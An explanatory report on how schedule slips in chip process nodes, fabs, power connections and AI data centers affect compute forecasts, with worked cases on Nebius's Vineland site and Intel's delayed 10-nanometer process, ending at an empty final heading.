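# Schedule delays in chip processes, fabs and AI data centers, and what they mean for compute forecasts

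## What has to be built before new AI compute exists

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the largest data centers now hold hundreds of thousands of them. New capacity takes years because it depends on several separate projects. A chipmaker has to develop a manufacturing process and build a factory to run it. Another company designs the accelerator, others supply the memory and server racks, and someone has to build the data center and supply it with electricity. Each company gives a date for its own part. People who forecast AI progress often start from how much compute will exist in a given year, so they rely on these dates, sometimes without looking at them.

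### From manufacturing process to finished chip

New AI compute depends first on a process node, a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Node names such as 10-nanometer, N3 and 18A no longer match a physical length. TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new node, building capacity for it and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. His example was A14, which TSMC plans to put into risk production (early manufacturing on a process that is not yet fully qualified) in 2027 and into volume production in 2028. Volume production means manufacturing at commercial scale with a high enough yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) to sell the product broadly. Intel's 10-nanometer process reached volume production years later than planned. Output from a new node is also small at first. TSMC's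 N2 node entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025 and made up 3% of the company's wafer revenue two quarters later.

A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's second fab in Arizona, where its first ran late, was structurally complete by April 2026, with volume production due in the second half of 2027. In October the company was still installing equipment there and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. That leaves at least fourteen months between a complete building and volume production, and much of that time goes into installing the manufacturing equipment, known as tool move-in, and getting it to work.

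Chipmakers have to do these two jobs at the same time. A fab meant to make A14 chips in 2028 has to be under construction by about 2026, a year before risk production begins, so TSMC commits billions to the building before it knows how well the process will yield. N3, by contrast, has been in volume production since late 2022, but TSMC doesn't have enough fabs to run it in. In April 2026 the company was planning three more, for 2027 and 2028.

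Accelerator designers also start work before the fab is ready. By July 2026, TSMC's customers were already submitting chip designs for its A14 process. Once a design is final and the process is running, making the chip takes months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a fab makes the logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Advanced packaging, which joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), takes place about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC calls its packaging technology CoWoS. Packaging cannot begin until both the die and the memory have arrived, so a shortage of either delays the accelerator.

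The main bottleneck among these inputs has changed quickly. In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, which suggests that packaging and memory were the limit. By March 2026 packaging was easing, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described N3 wafers and memory as the new constraints. The 12% was a share of all 3- to 5-nanometer production, and much of the apparent spare capacity disappeared when the main accelerator families all moved to N3 in the same year. TSMC could not add more machines because it had no cleanroom space for them. Chiam and colleagues also calculated that if phone makers gave up 5% of their N3 wafers, TSMC could make roughly 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided there was also enough memory and packaging.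 In October 2026, Wei still called the gap between demand and supply large and could not say whether it would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

### From rack to working cluster

The server racks that hold AI accelerators need a building that can power and cool them. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat from half a square meter of floor requires liquid cooling, which a hall designed for older servers may not have. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that chips are working one quarter after they are sold. This is a rule of thumb for guessing which chips a site contains, and it only holds if the site is ready for them.

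*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build. For the giant American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though the low end was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so its figures are more likely to understate build times than overstate them. Large sites also open in stages. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center to be running from March 2026 and the whole site from September 2027, so Fairwater's "opening" could have meant any date in those 18 months.

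A new data center also needs a power connection. Interconnection is the study, agreement and construction needed to connect a large load to the grid, and Song and colleagues give a timeline of 5 to 10 years for the grid side. Their figures for the time from planning to connection vary widely by location, from two years in Mumbai to ten in Tokyo and Amsterdam, and within the United States from two and a half in Dallas to seven in Virginia. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and some developers have completed data centers that they could not connect. One way to avoid the wait is on-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center for its own use. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later.

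Companies along the supply chain define "finished" differently. For counting compute, the useful milestone is the one that lets the next stage begin.

| Link | Who gives the date | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | The chipmaker, such as TSMC, Intel or Samsung | Yields support volume production |
| Fab | The same chipmaker, for one site | The site turns out good wafers at commercial scale |
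| Accelerator | The designer, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon | Chips ship in quantity, beyond samples |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Stacks at the required speed reach the packaging line |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC or an outside packaging firm | Packaged chips pass their tests |
| Server rack | The chip designer and the server maker | A tested rack reaches the site |
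| Building | The developer or cloud company | A hall has cooling and wiring and can take racks |
| Power connection | The utility, or the supplier of on-site generators | Energization: the hall can draw power for its computers |
| Working cluster | The cloud company or AI developer | The networked machines run real training or user traffic |

### Why the latest link sets the date

Chips, building and power connection can all progress at the same time, in different places and under different managers. They meet only at the end, when a crew installs the racks. The date of a working cluster is therefore

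cluster date = the latest of (racks on site, hall ready, power on) + time to install and test

A hypothetical site has its racks due in March, its hall in June and its power in September. If the racks come four months late, in July, the opening date doesn't change, because they would have sat in a warehouse until September anyway, whereas a two-month delay in power would delay the opening by two months. But if the developer brings in gas turbines and has power by April, the late racks, which outsiders previously had no reason to notice, become the reason the site can't open until after July.

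One company can hold idle chips while others wait for them. Around November 2025, while the industry as a whole was short of accelerators, TechRadar quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Microsoft lacked "warm shells", finished buildings with power, so a chip delivery that arrived a month late that autumn may not have reduced its compute at all, and a record of opening dates would not show the delay. Forecasters can also easily overestimate the effect of solving the power problem. If they move the opening date earlier by the full length of the power delay, they overlook other work that could still hold up the site.

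A site that depends on several parts is also less likely to be on time than any one of them. If racks, hall and power each have an 80% chance of being on time, and the three are independent, there is about a 51% chance that all of them are (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice they are not independent, because a shortage of electricians, for example, can delay both the hall and the substation. For the same individual odds, this makes it somewhat more likely that everything will be on time, but also more likely that several parts will be late together.

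### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually announce the size of data centers in gigawatts, which can refer to either facility power or IT power. Facility power is everything the site can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, excluding cooling, lighting and losses along the way. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about a site.

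Even IT power is well above what the accelerators use. For a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them, that switches and other IT equipment raise the total by a factor of 1.14, and that the rest of the facility raises it by another factor of 1.4, so facility power is 2.44 times GPU power. Out of one gigawatt of facility power, about 710 megawatts reach the IT equipment and about 410 reach the GPUs. Whether a site has reached a promised gigawatt can therefore depend on which measure is used. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, which is below a gigawatt by that measure but comfortably above it in facility power. All these figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

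Power says little about how much computing a site can do, because newer chips get more out of each watt. H100-equivalents deal with this by expressing different chips as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros and that doubles the rate on Nvidia's data sheets. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, which affect how much of that peak a real workload gets.

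Sites can rank differently by IT power than by compute. In late November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, but it had 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2. That is about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt at New Carlisle and 1,175 at Colossus 2. If a new accelerator is late and the owner fills the hall with the previous generation, the site can reach its planned power on schedule but have less compute than planned.

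Most such figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI bases its estimates on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and thinks 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 10% difference in power between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 could easily be measurement error.

### Why promised dates need a second estimate

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. Planners add up the steps in their plan, which leaves out unexpected problems such as a transformer failing its test. But a company may also announce an optimistic date on purpose, to please investors or keep a customer, so a missed date doesn't prove the fallacy.

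Reference-class forecasting estimates a new project's schedule from a set of similar past projects, called the reference class. The forecaster compares those projects' actual dates with the promised ones, uses the spread as the starting estimate, and then adjusts for the new project's particular features. Deciding which projects count as similar is difficult. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years, so a forecaster who had relied on ordinary data centers would have overestimated the time by a factor of six.

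How often do companies in this chain miss their dates, and by how much? How should forecasts based on compute account for these delays? Delays matter a lot because, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, a data center planned to match the record but finished seven months late opens with half the computing capacity of the largest site.

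## How to measure whether a promised date slipped

A slip is the time between the date a company promised for a milestone, called the baseline date, and the date it reached that same milestone. The subtraction is easy, but two people can study one project and get different answers because they chose different milestones or different promises. Working in this order prevents most of that:

1. Write down the exact milestone, including how much capacity it covers.
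2. Choose the baseline date, and note who gave it and when.
3. Record the scope and location: one hall, one site, or everything the company runs.
4. Find the date when the company reached the same milestone, preferably from someone other than the company.
5. Compute the slip and the slip ratio.

The two formulas are

slip = date reached − baseline date

slip ratio = actual duration ÷ planned duration

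Both durations in the ratio have to start on the same day, such as the day of the announcement. A ratio of 1 means the job was on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as planned.

A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, is a good example because outsiders watched it closely. The developer DataOne built it for Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out AI computing and has sold capacity at the site to Microsoft.

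### What DataOne and Nebius promised

In its March 2025 blog post *We’re introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland*, Nebius said the first phase in New Jersey would go live "this summer" after a 20-week build. Its press release (Nebius, 2025) gave only a best case, "as early as summer 2025". Neither gave a capacity for the first phase, and Nebius had nothing to add when a reporter asked for one, according to DCD's *Nebius to build 300MW data center in New Jersey*. A single working rack in September would therefore have kept the promise, which makes the promise useless as a baseline for measuring delay.

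DataOne's chief executive gave more specific targets in public posts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists them as 25 megawatts by July 2025, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. It also describes a four-month target for the whole 50-megawatt phase, which would put completion in July. The 50-megawatt phase therefore has two possible baselines, two months apart.

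It is unclear whether the 100 megawatts referred to one site or several. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat the figure as a target for Vineland, but in its blog post Nebius seems to have meant installed capacity across all its sites, which included Kansas City, Finland and Iceland. A company can miss a target for one site and still meet its overall target. Contracts can contain the same ambiguity. According to a securities filing that Equibles republishes, Microsoft may terminate a service if Nebius misses the agreed date, but only after a grace period and only if Nebius can't supply alternative capacity.

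### When the site reached each milestone

Fine Day Radio, a local station, reported on 30 July 2025 that the Vineland site was nearing completion (*Large AI Data Center in Vineland Close to Completion*, 2025). The shell went up very quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged progress from the chillers, the cooling machines on the roof, because a hall can't run its servers without them. They dated the first 25 megawatts to about October. In September an executive had called delivery of the full 50-megawatt building imminent, but a satellite image from 15 December showed the second batch of chillers still being installed. They estimate January or February 2026 for the full 50 megawatts.

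Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* also gives early 2026, but it cites the SemiAnalysis estimate, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Epoch AI's own evidence is a high-resolution image from 15 April 2026 that shows enough chillers in place. The images therefore show only that the second half became ready sometime in the four months between December and April.

Databases are a poor substitute for this kind of checking. Cleanview's *Nebius / DataOne Vineland Phase 1* lists 100 megawatts that became operational in 2025, which would mean no slip. Data Center Map's *Nebius New Jersey*, however, lists the site as still planned.

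Even "operational" needs a definition. In September 2026 New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million for running generators without a state permit and gave the company 45 days to get the permits or stop (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*). DataOne called the generators temporary and said it was moving to fuel cells. The site had been energized months earlier but did not yet have permanent power, so whether it counts as operational depends on which of these is the milestone.

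### The slip and the slip ratio

The table measures every duration from the announcement in March 2025.

| Milestone | Promised | Reached | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months | 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 |
| 50 MW, September target | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| 50 MW, four-month target | July 2025 | January or February 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2.5 to 2.75 |
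| 100 MW at this site | End of 2025 | Not by mid-July 2026 | More than 6 months | At least 1.6 |

So the first phase took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned four. DataOne was late by any of these measures, but Knuhtsen and colleagues call 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry, and Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as typical. A developer that promised 30 months and took 30 would have no slip, but would have delivered its compute a year and a half later than DataOne. The slip helps show how far to trust a promise, while a forecast of how much compute will exist depends on the actual opening date.

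The ratio of actual to planned time depends on the starting point. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to the end of May 2024, nine months before the announcement. Counted from then, the plan for 50 megawatts by September 2025 allowed 16 months and the work took about 20, so the ratio drops to about 1.3 while the slip stays at four to five months. Even counted from land clearing, the project was near the fast end of the normal range. The ratio also depends on the length of the plan, since a six-month delay gives a ratio of 2.5 on a job planned for four months but only 1.2 on one planned for 30 months.

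### Choices that change the answer

Companies often replace a date before they miss it. In June 2025 DataOne moved its first delivery from July to August, so the first 25 megawatts were three months late by the original date but two months late by the revised one. In January 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* (2026) reported that about 300 megawatts would be completed later that year. Anyone who used that date as the baseline would leave out the earlier delay.

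The choice of which promised date to measure from can change the measured delay by more than a year. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, said its 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it gave December 2026 for an "initial project phase", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A December 2026 opening would be about 15 months late against the first date and on time against the second. The second date may also cover less of the site.

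Which promise to use depends on the date the forecaster is judging. A forecaster should compare a new announcement with other companies' first announcements. If the opening is three months away, the forecaster should instead use the dates other companies gave three months before their own openings. It's best to record every promise and the day it was made, so that both comparisons are possible.

When a company promises only a year or a quarter, measuring the delay also requires a rule for which day counts as the deadline. If a site promised "in 2025" opens in mid-February 2026, it is six weeks late measured from the last day of the year, but seven and a half months late measured from the middle. The last day is the safer baseline, because until then the company hasn't broken its promise. For a promised quarter, the two rules differ by only about six weeks. Using both rules in one data set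 can make it show delays that never happened.

Vineland, like Microsoft's Fairwater, is opening in stages. Its first 25 megawatts came three or four months before the next 25. Comparing the promised date for full capacity with the date the first hall began working understates the slip, and comparing the promised date for the first hall with the date of full capacity overstates it.

The measured delay for a group of projects depends on whether each project counts equally or in proportion to its size. If nine 50-megawatt sites open on time and one 1,000-megawatt site opens a year late, 10% of the projects are late and the average slip is 1.2 months. Weighted by capacity, 69% is late and the average slip is 8.3 months. Equal weighting suits someone judging a single site of ordinary size, but a forecast of total compute needs weighting by capacity. Surveys of late data centers can report different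 delays just because they weight the projects differently.

### Unfinished and cancelled projects

A study that counts only completed projects understates delay, because the projects with the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished. For example, the 100 megawatts at Vineland were late and still unfinished in July 2026, so their final slip was unknown and such a study would have left them out. Sampling every data center that opened in 2025 causes the same problem less visibly, because it leaves out those promised for 2025 that hadn't opened by the end of that year. Choosing projects by their promised dates avoids this.

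A survival curve can show the share of projects still unfinished a given number of months after their promised dates. It uses data from unfinished projects as well as finished ones. Medical researchers use such curves to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial.

Suppose ten data centers have passed their promised dates. Five have opened, with slips of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 months. Of the five unfinished ones, two are 4 months past their dates, one is 8 months past and two are 12 months past.

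| Months late | Projects still in the count | Openings | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 37% |

The six-month row leaves out the two unfinished projects that are only four months late so far, because nobody knows yet whether they will be open at six months. One of the remaining five opens at six months, so the unfinished share falls to four-fifths of 70%, or 56%. The curve first drops below half at nine months, so the median slip is nine months, compared with only three for the five completed projects.

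The method assumes that projects that leave the count early would have opened at the same rate as the rest. This assumption can fail if, for example, the newest projects are also the most ambitious.

Cancelled projects should stay in the count permanently as projects that never open. Removing a project on the day it is cancelled would mean assuming that it would have opened eventually. If developers cancel a fifth of their projects, the curve levels off at 20% instead of falling to zero.

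The stage of each project also matters. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most cancellations come at the earliest stage, before a project has permits, a committed tenant or a grid connection, so a cancellation rate for all announcements would greatly overstate the risk for a half-built site. They also describe developers who withdraw a proposal before a public vote and then file it again in a more receptive community. The original site counts as cancelled, but some of its capacity may still be built elsewhere, which is another reason to record locations.

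### Why an announced date may not be a median forecast

A median forecast is a date the forecaster thinks there is an even chance of meeting. If a company's announced dates were accurate medians and its projects were independent, the chance of missing six in a row would be 1 in 64. A longer run of misses is strong evidence that the dates aren't accurate medians, though it is weaker evidence if a single shortage delayed several of the projects. A run of misses doesn't show why the dates are too early.

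The company may be too optimistic. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, and its schedule depended on precast and prefabricated parts. An executive later blamed late deliveries from a few suppliers. A date may also start as an early internal target meant to keep contractors moving, then reach the public without the warning that it holds only if everything goes well. Either explanation could apply to Nebius's 20 weeks.

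Other companies can benefit from announcing an early date even if they miss it, because it can help them attract investors, subsidies or customers. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a campus of up to 400 megawatts in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of the campus a year later.

Developers may also want a place in a grid queue. By April 2026, companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, nearly five times the state's record demand. Speculative requests began to slow once Texas required applicants to prove they controlled the site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, which suggests that many had applied mainly because it was cheap.

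Comparing the date a company gives the press with the dates it gives lenders, permit offices and customers can help tell these motives apart. If lenders get a later date, the public date was never the company's median estimate. Physical and financial commitments are also evidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. A developer with none of these has little basis for any date.

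Penalties make a date more credible. Microsoft's contract with Nebius is worth up to about $17.4 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), and roughly $7 billion of that is upfront payments that depend on deployment. If Nebius misses its delivery schedule, Microsoft can claim service credits or terminate part of the deal. So Nebius would lose money by promising Microsoft a date it didn't believe, and might even pad the schedule. When Nebius announced the deal in September 2025, it told the public only that deliveries would start "later this year".

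False statements about work already done are harder to explain as optimism. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but also suggests that the company may have timed the claim to make the project look further along than it was.

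## Why Intel's 10-nanometer process was years late

Intel developed its 10-nanometer process for PC and server processors and first expected to have it in 2015. Laptops with 10-nanometer chips reached shops in volume in late 2019, which was about four years late by Intel's first promise but on time by a later one. The case is useful to anyone judging a chipmaker's dates because it left a long public record of promises, explanations and warning signs.

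### The promises and the products

In September 2012 Mark Bohr, who directed process integration at Intel, said that 10-nanometer processors were due in 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). At its 2013 investor meeting, Intel promised that the process would be "ready in 2015", as summarized in Converge Digest's *Intel from silicon to platforms*. This promise was slightly weaker, because a process is ready before anyone can buy a processor made on it.

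Sources disagree on the next target date. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) and *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* (Burt, 2015) give the second half of 2016, while *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process* (Electronic Design, 2018) gives the first half. Intel said in April 2015 that it had not disclosed any 10-nanometer schedule, which seems inconsistent with its statements in 2012 and 2013.

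Intel made its clearest promise in July 2015, when Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, moved the first 10-nanometer product, a processor called Cannon Lake, to the second half of 2017. In Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), he said he meant "millions of units", not samples or small volumes. By March 2017 the wording was much looser. Mistry (2017) wrote in *10 nm technology leadership*, a set of slides for investors, that the process was "on track to commence manufacturing" in the second half of the year, which Intel could achieve with a few wafers.

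In December 2017, analysts still could not buy a 10-nanometer Intel chip to take apart (James, 2017, *IEDM 2017*). A month later, Intel said it had begun shipping its 10-nanometer Cannon Lake chips in small volumes, but it would not name the buyers. According to TechPowerUp, the analysis firm TechInsights eventually found one, a low-end Core i3, in a Lenovo laptop.

In April 2018 Krzanich moved volume production from the second half of 2018 into 2019. That July, Intel promised 10-nanometer PCs in stores for the 2019 holiday season, with data-center products "shortly after", according to bit-tech's *Intel pushes 10nm back to late 2019*. It met the PC deadline. Intel (2019) announced in July 2019 that it was shipping Ice Lake, its first 10-nanometer laptop family made in volume. The server version arrived only in April 2021, more than 15 months after the holiday season. Intel's main desktop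 processors stayed on the 14-nanometer process until November 2021.

Each delay in the table runs from the last day of the promised period to the second half of 2019, when Ice Lake first shipped and then reached stores.

| Promise made | Promised for | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2013 | 2015 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| By early 2015, known secondhand | Second half of 2016 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 | 1.5 to 2 years |
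| By early 2018 | Second half of 2018 | 7 to 12 months |
| April 2018 | 2019 | None |

The plan allowed about 40 months from Bohr's talk, but the work took 82 to 88, a slip ratio of about 2.1 to 2.2. The ratio is 1.6 to 1.8 when counted from July 2015.

The length of the delay depends on the milestone as much as on the baseline. If the small Cannon Lake shipments count, Intel met the March 2017 promise. But in July 2015 Krzanich had also said that 10-nanometer chips would make up a large percentage of Intel's processors. According to HotHardware's *Intel 10nm Fab Capacity Outpaces 14nm*, Intel was making more 10-nanometer than 14-nanometer wafers by July 2021. Measured strictly against Krzanich's statement, the delay could therefore be as long as three and a half years.

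### How Intel planned to fit 2.7 times as many transistors

Intel wanted to raise transistor density from 37.5 million to 100.8 million per square millimeter, a factor of about 2.7. Krzanich later said the target for the previous node had been 2.4, and that other chipmakers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0.

Mistry's slides show where the 2.7 came from. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of a few transistors each, so the way to raise density is to shrink the cell. Intel cut the cell's height from 399 to 272 nanometers and the spacing between gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off, from 70 to 54. Together these reduce a cell to 0.68 × 0.77, or about 0.53, of its old area. That alone would have raised density about 1.9 times, within the range Krzanich gave for other companies. Two changes of layout saved roughly another 10% and 20%:

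0.53 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38

This is close to Intel's own figure of 0.37, and 1 ÷ 0.37 is 2.7.

The 10% came from moving the metal contact that connects to each gate. Chipmakers had placed it to one side of the working transistor, where there was room for error. Intel put it directly on top, a few nanometers from the contacts to the transistor's two ends. If the gate contact touches either of them, the transistor shorts out. To prevent this, Intel covered the two kinds of contact with different protective materials, so that etching a hole to one leaves the other sealed. This added three manufacturing steps, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018). The 20% came from the border between neighboring cells, where Intel replaced two inactive "dummy" gates with a single deep, narrow gap.

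Smaller spacing also made the chip harder to print. Lithography prints a pattern by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Intel's machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which can't print lines 34 nanometers apart in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and print much finer lines, but Intel had planned the process without them. It relied instead on self-aligned quadruple patterning. For the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, it works like this:

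1. Print lines 136 nanometers apart in a temporary layer.
2. Coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line itself. Two strips of film remain for every line, so the spacing is now 68 nanometers.
3. Transfer that pattern to a second temporary layer and repeat the trick, which brings the spacing down to 34 nanometers.
4. Etch the fins into the silicon and clear away the film.

An error in the width of the first line carries through to the finished fins. Quadruple patterning adds four steps per layer compared with the double patterning Intel already used, by WikiChip Fuse's count, and Intel needed it on three layers. Krzanich said some features took four, five or six layers of patterning. Quadruple patterning needs no extra exposures, so he was probably including the separate masks used to cut long parallel lines into usable pieces.

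Intel also switched from copper to cobalt in the narrowest wires. Copper wires need a lining to stop the metal from leaking into the insulation, and since the lining can't get much thinner, it takes up more of the wire as wires shrink. Copper's resistance also rises once a wire is only about 40 nanometers wide, because electrons start to scatter off its sides. Cobalt has nearly four times the resistance of copper in bulk, but its resistance rises less in narrow wires, and it can work with a lining one nanometer thick. WikiChip Fuse describes Intel's process as the first to use cobalt wiring in high-volume manufacturing.

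### How small losses multiply into low yield

A chip works only if every step worked on it. A standard simple model of yield is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Each manufacturing step adds its own defects to D. The example below is illustrative and uses invented defect rates. The established steps together cause 0.1 defects per square centimeter, and Intel adds 20 new steps that cause 0.05 each. Twenty is a plausible number, since quadruple patterning on three layers adds 12 steps and the new gate contacts add three, before any allowance for cobalt.

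| Process | D | Yield, 1 cm² laptop chip | Yield, 5 cm² server chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established steps only | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |
| With 20 new steps | 1.1 | 33% | 0.4% |
| One new step perfected | 1.05 | 35% | 0.5% |
| All new steps five times cleaner | 0.3 | 74% | 22% |

Each of the 20 new steps would spoil only about one laptop chip in 20 on its own, but together they spoil most of the chips. If engineers spend months perfecting one step, yield rises by only two percentage points. Server chips are larger than laptop chips and need a much cleaner process, which helps explain why Intel could sell 10-nanometer laptop chips in 2019 but had no mainstream 10-nanometer server chip until 2021.

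The model assumes that defects are random and independent, but real process steps interact. For example, slightly misplaced fins leave less room for error when the contacts go on top. Introducing many new steps together can therefore reduce yield more than the model predicts.

### What Intel admitted and what outsiders inferred

Krzanich gave Intel's fullest explanation in April 2018. According to Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript 2018* (2018), he blamed the delay on defects from repeated patterning without EUV and on a density target with which Intel "bit off a little too much". He said the transistors worked and performed as planned. When an analyst asked whether the design libraries (the ready-made cells that designers use) might be flawed, he said no, because Intel couldn't ship chips if they were. In July Bob Swan, by then interim chief executive, said the challenge was delivering all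 of the process's revolutionary parts, which comes close to saying that Intel had changed too many things at once.

Krzanich didn't mention cobalt, but in *What is Intel's problem with cobalt on 10nm*, the journalist Charlie Demerjian (2018) repeated his claim from almost a year earlier that the new metal was causing trouble. His site, SemiAccurate, also put early yields below 10%, even counting partly working chips. Both claims are hard to check because Intel kept its yields secret. The yield claim does fit one of the two Cannon Lake versions that Shilov describes, which had two cores and no graphics, since chipmakers often sell partly defective chips with the faulty section switched off.

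Intel's decision not to expand production in 2018, which it made for cost reasons, also suggests that its yield was low. A denser process can be economical at a lower yield because each wafer holds more chips. In Mistry's slides, a whole processor shrinks to 0.43 of its former area. If 14-nanometer chips yielded 80% and a wafer cost the same on both processes, 10-nanometer chips would match their cost per working chip at a yield of about 34%. If the new wafers cost 50% more, the required yield would be 52%. Intel's yield was probably below some threshold of this kind. The threshold would have been higher if the new chips had sold for less. They might have, because SemiAccurate read Intel's 2017 charts as showing that the first version of the process would be slower than the improved 14-nanometer one.

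The patterning explanation is the best supported, because Intel gave it in both 2015 and 2018. It also flatters Intel, because excessive ambition sounds better than poor management. Latimer thought complacency may also have contributed, because Intel's 14-nanometer chips had no direct competition (*In Intels Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short*, 2018). He conceded that outsiders could only speculate about which of the new techniques was doing the most harm.

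### Why the delay came out in pieces

After 2015, each announcement pushed the date back by about a year. This can happen without dishonesty, because a bad fault in one step can hide faults in others that engineers find only after fixing the first. In April 2018 Krzanich said that Intel understood the yield issues and had defined improvements. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* noted that Intel had not yet tested the improvements in high-volume manufacturing.

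Intel also made a forecast that looked reasonable but turned out wrong. In July 2015, Krzanich planned for 10-nanometer to take about two and a half years because, by his account, each of the previous two nodes had taken that long. He said customers had told Intel that predictability mattered as much as reaching the leading edge. This was reference-class forecasting from only two cases. In Shilov's list of the years when Intel's nodes entered production, six consecutive gaps from 1999 to 2011 lasted two years each, the next lasted three, and the gap before 10-nanometer volume production lasted about five. Krzanich had noticed that the gaps were getting longer, but he didn't plan for them to lengthen further.

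Delay also cost Intel relatively little. The company had its best first quarter ever in 2018, and said it had raised the performance of its 14-nanometer products by more than 70% since the first ones. Krzanich said this gave the company "breathing room". Intel could reuse about 80% of its equipment from one node to the next, so delay left relatively little of it idle. A company without a profitable older process would have had to face the problem sooner.

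By 2017, Intel was probably also choosing words that made the problem look smaller. It reduced its promise from millions of units to the start of manufacturing, and it wouldn't name a customer for the chips that supposedly fulfilled it. SemiAccurate called those shipments a PR stunt. This evidence doesn't show that Intel knew in 2015 that its new date was impossible.

### What outsiders could have seen earlier

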